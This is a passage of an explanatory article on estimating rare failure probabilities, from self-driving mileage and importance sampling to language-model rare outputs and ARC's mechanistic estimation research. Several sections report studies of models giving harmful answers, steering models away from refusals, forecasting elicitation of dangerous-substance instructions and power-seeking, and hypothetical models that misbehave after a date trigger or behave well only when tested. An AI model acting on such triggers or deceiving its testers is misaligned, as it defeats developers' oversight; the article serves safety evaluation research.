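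### How many miles a safe car must drive

The figure of 275 million miles without a fatality comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They made the same calculation for less serious events.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
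|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event needed to match that rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |

Both calculations use 95% confidence. The last row uses the relative-error formula again. A 20% margin requires about 96 events of any kind, and injuries accumulate about 70 times as fast as deaths.

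Waymo has now driven about the distance in the first calculation. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The RAND rates give a rough idea of how much chance could affect such a result. Over 270 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 reported injuries. An 82% reduction would leave 37, and chance alone could move that count by about 12 in either direction. The reduction would then lie between roughly 76% and 88%, far from zero. Waymo's benchmark differs because it counts crashes instead of injured people and adjusts for where the company's cars drive.

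Even if Waymo's cars caused no deaths over the same 270 million miles, that distance would be slightly too short to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers would cause 2.9 deaths over that distance on average, so equally dangerous cars would have a 5.3% chance of causing none and a 21% chance of causing at most one. If Waymo's cars also reduced deaths by 82%, they would cause one about every 510 million miles, and measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 49 billion miles.

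Inferring the death rate from the injury rate may well be reasonable, but it assumes that the car avoids fatal crashes about as well as minor ones. A car could prevent most low-speed collisions in cities and still be no better than a human driver at avoiding fatal high-speed crashes.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. In importance sampling, the simulator draws cases from a different distribution, called the proposal. Each failure then counts with a weight:

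weight = probability of the case in the stated distribution / probability of the case in the proposal

A case that the proposal makes 50 times as likely counts for one-fiftieth as much, so the average of the weighted scores still has an expected value of p.

Suppose the controller's scenarios vary continuously, and 1% of them are fast encounters. One in 1,000 fast encounters fails and no slow ones do, so the failure probability p is 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000. Plain sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate p with a typical error of 10% of its value.

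An engineer who suspects that speed is the problem makes half of the simulated encounters fast. Each fast encounter is now 50 times as likely as before, so its weight is 0.02. Of 200,000 runs, 100,000 are fast and about 100 fail. The estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 200,000, which is one in 100,000. It has the same 10% precision as before with one-fiftieth of the runs.

Now suppose that one in 99,000 slow encounters also ends in a violation, perhaps because of a rare sensor fault, and the engineer doesn't know this. This doubles p to two in 100,000. The 100,000 slow runs include about one such failure on average, and there is a 36% chance that they include none. In that case, the engineer reports half the true value, apparently accurate to within 10%. If one slow failure does appear, that single run, with a weight of 1.98, roughly doubles the estimate.

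The method is still unbiased, because occasional high estimates balance the low ones. But if the engineer had simulated only fast encounters, the estimate would have stayed at half of p no matter how many runs followed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) requires the proposal to give a positive probability to everything the original system can produce, which rules out this permanent error. One way to meet this requirement is to mix some of the original distribution into the proposal, as the engineer did by keeping half the encounters slow. A finite sample can still miss a rare route.

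### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The engineer gives every run a score for how close it came to a violation and sets a series of levels for that score. The failure probability is then a product:

p = chance of reaching level 1 × chance of reaching level 2 from level 1 × … × chance of a violation from the last level

With six factors of 10% each, p is one in a million. Estimating a factor of 10% takes few runs, though the simulator needs runs that have already reached the previous level.

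Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a version that sets the levels during the run. For the controller, the simulator might begin with 5,400 random scenarios and set the first level so that the closest 10% reach it. It discards the others and makes ten copies of each survivor. It then changes each copy slightly at random, using a rule that preserves the original distribution, and rejects any change that takes the scenario back below the level. The next round starts with the resulting scenarios.

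With 5,400 independent runs, the square of the relative error in each factor is 9/5,400. Six of these add up to 1%, so the relative error of the product is 10%. The six factors take 32,400 runs in total, instead of 100 million. In practice the saving is smaller, because copies resemble the scenarios they came from and carry less information than independent runs.

A badly chosen score can make the simulator miss a class of failures. Suppose half of all violations happen when a sensor fails at the worst moment in an encounter that would otherwise be safe. Nearly identical encounters with a working sensor are not near misses, so the simulator discards them in the first round. It spends the remaining rounds refining ordinary near misses, where small changes are unlikely to produce that fault at the right time. The estimate would probably be about half of p, and nothing in the results would suggest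 a problem.

Both methods also deliberately produce many failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This risk matters when the system under test can affect the world outside the simulator.

### Rare outputs in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem, since people may send a popular model billions of requests a day. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well importance sampling works on models with one, two or four layers, which were small enough to measure the true probability by brute force. They counted it as a "failure" when a model's top prediction was a particular token (a word or part of a word).

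The study used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. For each kind, it ran about 4.3 billion inputs and selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had about 65,000 model calls per token. For a token with a probability of one in a million, plain sampling with that budget has a 94% chance of never producing it.

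Both importance-sampling methods use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the target token's score. One method raises the probability of each helpful input token separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The table converts each method's average squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, into the typical factor by which its estimates were off.

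| Model | Same guess for every token | Tokens adjusted separately | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

An error by a factor of five is large by ordinary statistical standards, but an estimate that rough is still useful when the candidates span a factor of 10,000. The random walk did better on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on how tokens interact.

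These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens' true probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero and their measures of error can't handle zeros. Someone testing a real system would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the adjustment and found that both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

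Their own splitting method searches among the model's internal activity patterns instead of its input text. Its estimates were centered close to the true values, but they varied more from token to token than those of the strongest competing method, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity. The splitting method's worst underestimates occurred because the distribution used to represent the activity patterns fit them poorly. The splitting method scored better on most models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the extrapolation method scored better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

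The true values are themselves uncertain for very rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability is typically off by about half.

All of these tests also used a very simple setup, in which the researchers knew the exact input distribution, chose each input token independently and looked at only one output token. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling requires finding at least one input that triggers the behavior, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of how often each one occurs.

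In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the documents they give it, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies. If no test input convinces the model that it is 2032, sampling methods that depend on finding such an input will estimate the probability of misbehavior as zero.

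### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can, on rare occasions, get a bad answer. Angell and colleagues sent five models 313 harmful requests without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

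To measure these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity away from refusals. They then sampled from a version adjusted to stay closer to the original, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. Brute force with 10,000 samples gives little information about much rarer answers, so the comparison doesn't establish how accurate the method is for them.

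### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst request will be in a set far larger than the one they test. They give each request an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. Even a request that has never produced a bad answer can have a measurable elicitation probability, so a test with no failures can still be used to estimate how close the model came to failing.

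The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern for which plotting −ln(−ln(elicitation probability)) against the logarithm of the number of requests gives a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

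For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and the top 0.1% reach e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. The exponent halved when the top fraction became ten times smaller. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of around e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the worst of 100,000 around e⁻²·⁵, or 8%.

The researchers checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also tested the method on models that were given various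 instructions and chose between a harmless action and one such as seeking power. Its average error there was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method.

Most of the misuse forecasts measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that directly. Measuring harmful answers in general requires repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that used such sampling, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

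The forecast depends on two assumptions that the test data cannot fully check. The first is that the line, which is fitted to only ten points, stays straight beyond the largest tested value. The second is that requests in actual use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study people who adapt their requests to the model's behavior, as attackers usually would.

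### Running without a time limit

More computing power would eventually solve many of these problems, but some questions have no statistical answer at any sample size unless the engineer knows something else about the system. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance of coming up on each toss, and 0 if it has none. A run of tails cannot distinguish the two cases, however long it is, because the chance of heads could be small enough to make such a run unsurprising.

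The same holds for a server meant to run indefinitely, with a crash in place of heads. A million hours without a crash is good evidence that the server won't crash in the next thousand hours, but it is no evidence against a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing each hour, which would make an eventual crash certain.

The engineer can give a guarantee if the probability of every possible step has a known lower limit. If a coin either cannot land heads or has at least a 1% chance of doing so, 299 tails in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it cannot. In a system with many states, though, a failure may require a long series of unlikely steps. Kueffner and colleagues report that a general method based on such a lower limit needs an astronomical number of samples even for toy examples. It is usually more practical to examine the model's description to find out which steps are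 possible.

### Averages that one outcome can dominate

Budde and colleagues could not give an upper limit for average rewards, and simulation cannot give one for average costs either if individual costs have no known maximum. Suppose the engineer simulates 20,000 repairs and none costs more than $100. There might still be a one-in-a-million accident that costs $1 billion, which would add $1,000 to the average cost. There is a 98% chance that this accident would not occur in any of the 20,000 runs.

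In theory, knowing the model's structure helps. If the model has finitely many states and every run eventually ends, very long runs are so rare that they hardly affect the average beyond some length, which the engineer can calculate. Budde and colleagues do this for a model with only five states, where every possible step has a probability of at least 5% and each visit to a state adds at most 1 to the run's total. Their formula gives a cutoff of more than 500 million steps to keep the contribution of longer runs to the average below 1. Under Hoeffding's bound, estimating the average of the remaining runs to within 1 would then take over 10¹⁷ runs.

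### Quantiles and tail averages

Quantiles often work better than averages when a few outcomes may be enormous. The 90% quantile of repair cost is the amount that 90% of repairs do not exceed. An expensive accident that happens once in a million repairs has almost no effect on it.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, show how to calculate sound intervals for quantiles from random runs. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of runs at or below each threshold differs from the true probability by no more than the Okamoto–Hoeffding margin for a single probability, for all thresholds simultaneously. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the true 30% quantile lies between the observed 25.7% and 34.3% quantiles.

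Because one band covers every threshold, the engineer can calculate intervals for several quantiles and averages without dividing δ among them. In one example, the researchers simulated a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states. After 1,000 runs, the 30% quantile of the number of draws was between 10 and 11. The same runs gave a lower limit of 11.8 for the average number of draws, but no upper limit.

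They also estimate tail averages, known in finance as conditional value at risk. They average the lowest outcomes, which are the bad ones if the outcomes are profits or rewards. For the lowest 30% in the coupon model, the interval was 7.3 to 9.2. The upper limit doesn't require a known maximum because this average excludes the highest outcomes. An engineer estimating the average cost of the most expensive 30% of repairs would still need a known maximum cost to get an upper limit.

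Extreme quantiles are hard to bound because they depend on rare events. An upper limit on the 99.9% quantile requires a margin smaller than 0.1 percentage points, which takes more than 1.8 million runs at 95% confidence. An engineer who needs only that quantile can instead use the largest result from 2,995 runs as the limit, since the chance that all of them fall below the true quantile is less than 5%.

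## Estimates deduced from a system's structure without a proof

An engineer who gives up a proof's guarantee can sometimes estimate a failure probability from the system's structure within a fixed budget, even when a proof would take far too long and the failure is too rare to appear in random runs.

A heuristic argument needs less computation than a proof because it presumes that small errors nobody has analyzed will mostly cancel, unless there is a known reason why they should not. Suppose a calculation leaves 10,000 errors, each 0.01 in size, that might be positive or negative. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100, in case they all have the same sign. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 1. The compact proofs of small transformers' accuracy lost much of their strength because the researchers could not show that such errors cancel.

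### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, asks whether a general framework for this kind of reasoning exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, has pursued the question since. The presumption in the title is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

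Mathematicians have long used such estimates to count twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were independent, about one number in (ln x)² would start a pair, which gives roughly 6,250 pairs below a million. The actual count is 8,169. The estimate is low because the two events are related. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the chance that both are odd. A similar correction for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter. Corrections for all the primes together multiply it by 1.32, giving about 8,250 pairs.

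ARC expects heuristic arguments in general to work like this. They can be badly wrong, but when one fails, a better argument should exist that accounts for the failure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the idea to rare failures. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three conditions to hold at once, each holds for one input in a million, and the system's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to produce one catastrophe, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

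Three million runs, one million per condition, give only a very rough figure, though. A million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three never appears, which makes the product zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the product is typically within about 17% of the true value. That is still a tiny fraction of the runs direct sampling would need.

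A hidden connection between the conditions is a more serious risk. Suppose one input in a billion makes all three conditions true. Each condition then becomes only 0.1% more common, which these runs could not detect, but the true probability that all three hold is a billion times the estimate. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs.

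### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of system, a deductive method can estimate the average output with a squared error that is, on average, no larger than that of random sampling. The method would take the same time as sampling, up to a constant factor.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes 1/ε² times as long as one run, and the average squared error is ε² times the variance of a single run. The tolerance ε is therefore the typical error divided by the standard deviation of one run, which is about 0.007 for 20,000 runs. Let M(c, x) be the system's output for a setting c and a random input x, and let G(c) be the deductive estimate for that setting. The principle requires that G take time proportional to 1/ε² runs and that

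average over c of [G(c) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of [variance over x of M(c, x)]

The method may also use an explanation of the system's structure, which can be about as long as the system's description. People don't have to be able to read it. If the formula had no setting c, the explanation could satisfy it just by containing the answer. But c has many possible values, and the explanation is too short to contain the answer for each one.

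The principle also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning deduced from how the system works. ARC has not formally defined the term, but its working rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones.

Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a function of 30 bits has an average output of zero, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs tried. A sampling method generalizes from these outputs and estimates the average as 1, because randomly drawn inputs are very likely to be representative. A mechanistic method gives 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million. It counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of zero for all the others, because nothing in the analysis connects them to the known ones. If the function does always return 1, the mechanistic estimate will be far too low until someone supplies the reason it does.

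ARC accepts this restriction because it wants estimates for AI systems that might behave well only when they recognize that they are being tested. An estimate based on why a system behaves well can change when that reason no longer applies.

The default guess can also be very accurate. ARC uses the example of whether a whole number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. Assuming that the two are equally common gives an estimate of 50% without testing any numbers. Among the first million numbers, 499,735 have an even number of prime factors, so the guess is off by less than 0.03 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 3.6 million draws for its typical error to be that small. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the difference between the two counts grows hardly faster than the square root of how many numbers are counted, much as it would for coin tosses, but the guess can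 be made without proving the hypothesis.

### Why deduction might keep up with sampling

ARC's argument for the principle is that a deviation too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits, a simple analysis predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. The cause might be that several gates share inputs, so their outputs are related. Including this in an explanation would improve the estimate without any runs.

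Another possibility is that only ten of the bits affect the output, and that 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1 for no deeper reason. Once the explanation identifies the ten bits, a program can check all 1,024 combinations. If the budget covers only 512 of them, the program can assume that half of the rest give a 1. The typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. Deduction gains little when most of the remaining detail is effectively random, which is why the general principle is only that deduction can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for systems with a lot of structure.

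Nobody has proved the principle. ARC has methods that compete with sampling on some random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true, or estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

### Following a distribution through a network

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022, estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. It starts with a summary of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that summary.

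The summary consists of cumulants. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second is its variance or, for two quantities, their covariance, which measures how they vary together. The third measures how lopsided a distribution is. A normal distribution's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so the higher ones describe how far a distribution is from normal.

Consider a small network whose input x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

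a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = max(0, a + b − 1)

Let z stand for a + b − 1. Both a and b have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so z has a mean μ of 2 × 0.399 − 1, or −0.202. The mean of y depends on the whole distribution of z. If z were normal with standard deviation σ, it would be

mean of y = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

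The simplest calculation tracks only means and variances and assumes a and b are uncorrelated. The variance of z is then 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.238. But a and b are never both positive, so their covariance is −0.159. Including this covariance reduces the variance of z to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.153.

The distribution of z also has a long upper tail, with a third cumulant κ₃ of 0.218. Correcting for this skew adds −μκ₃φ(μ/σ)/(6σ³), or about 0.013, to the estimate.

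| Cumulants included | Estimated mean of y | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.238 | 43% too high |
| Covariances as well | 0.153 | 8% too low |
| Third cumulants as well | 0.165 | 0.7% too low |
| Exact calculation | 0.167 | none |

The estimate with third cumulants has an error of only 0.7%, and random sampling would need about 90,000 runs to be typically as accurate. But the cumulant method alone does not show that the error is this small.

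The higher cumulants take a lot of computation in larger networks. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 ordered pairs of units and 16.8 million ordered triples. Engineers can fit the calculation to a computing budget by choosing the highest order of cumulant to include.

### Results for random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. They used random weights, as in a network before training, and normally distributed inputs.

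For layers of n units, one run takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches the same order of error in time proportional to n/ε², which it does by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form. The result applies when ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Sampling would need about n² runs to bring the squared error down to about 1/n². The proof also assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mostly used ReLU units.

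Covariances between different units shrink as the network gets wider, but each unit's own variance does not. Treating the two alike leaves an error that persists at any width. The algorithm therefore calculates cumulants more accurately when they involve the same unit more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the method no longer did as well as sampling in wide networks.

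They measured errors against averages from about 17 billion random runs per network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, cumulant propagation outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it included fourth cumulants.

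The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about two in a million. Plain sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that. Cumulant propagation beat all the alternatives tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

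### What the theorem leaves uncertain

Wu and colleagues' theorem limits the average squared error over randomly drawn networks. At most 1% of those networks can have a squared error at least 100 times the average, but a user cannot tell whether a particular network is one of them. The stated confidence of an estimate from random runs holds for every network.

A trained network's weights are also not drawn at random. The method in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* starts with normal distributions and tracks the lowest-order deviations from them. Training can make particular higher-order deviations important, and the current algorithm cannot identify which ones. ARC hopes to identify them by updating an explanation of the network after each training step.

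The published programs often take longer than sampling, even when they perform fewer arithmetic operations. Most of their running time is spent on minor steps that the researchers have not optimized. The method also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, which engineers rarely have for real data.

When it announced a public contest in mid-2026, ARC acknowledged that its methods also break down as networks get deeper, but it expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

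### A contest between deduction and sampling

Contestants write a program that estimates the average outputs of random networks within a fixed number of operations. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, allows any method, including sampling.

The main opening phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. In one contestant's report, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, covariance propagation had a squared error about 20 times that of an improved form of sampling.

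The organizers then changed the networks to 1,024 units and 16 layers to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. *Everything we tried*, 504aldo's detailed account of one entry, reports that Wu and colleagues' algorithm with third cumulants would have needed 3.7 times the budget. A more efficient version used about a quarter of the budget. Adding third cumulants reduced the squared error of covariance propagation by a factor of nearly 90, and an approximate treatment of fourth cumulants halved the remaining error.

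The contest score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a minimum share if the entry used less. 504aldo's entry scored about 200 times better than pure sampling, but ranked only around tenth in September. 504aldo fitted the rule for fourth cumulants to eight of the public networks, so the entry was not purely deductive, and the rule may fail for networks with other shapes or weights.

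The two phases suggest that the better method depends on the ratio of depth to width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K, the squared error of their method relative to the variance of a single run is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. L/n was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second.

### Can the method reach trained networks?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is skeptical and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a series of posts that ARC recommends.

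One objection is that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. Anyone explaining the network has to take such facts as given. But if they can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, their explanation gives no protection against a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of fact.

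Under ARC's plan, researchers may use samples to learn what the inputs are like but must deduce what the network does with them. ARC argues for this difference on the grounds that training has optimized the network to look good to its developers, possibly by deceiving them, whereas nothing has optimized the outside world for that purpose. ARC has done little detailed work on this part of the plan.

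Matolcsi also doubted that the search for explanations would use its computing time well. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering gravity before it reached anything relevant to safety.

ARC now aims to explain all the structure that a network has learned. Extra computing time would then go into the remaining unstructured detail. This goal is more ambitious, but it avoids having to choose which facts deserve an explanation.

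Cryptography suggests another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, efficient analysis after training would fail in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record new structure as training creates it.

Small trained networks are already a demanding test. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, said in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that the organization could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

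Christiano thinks that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that there is less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
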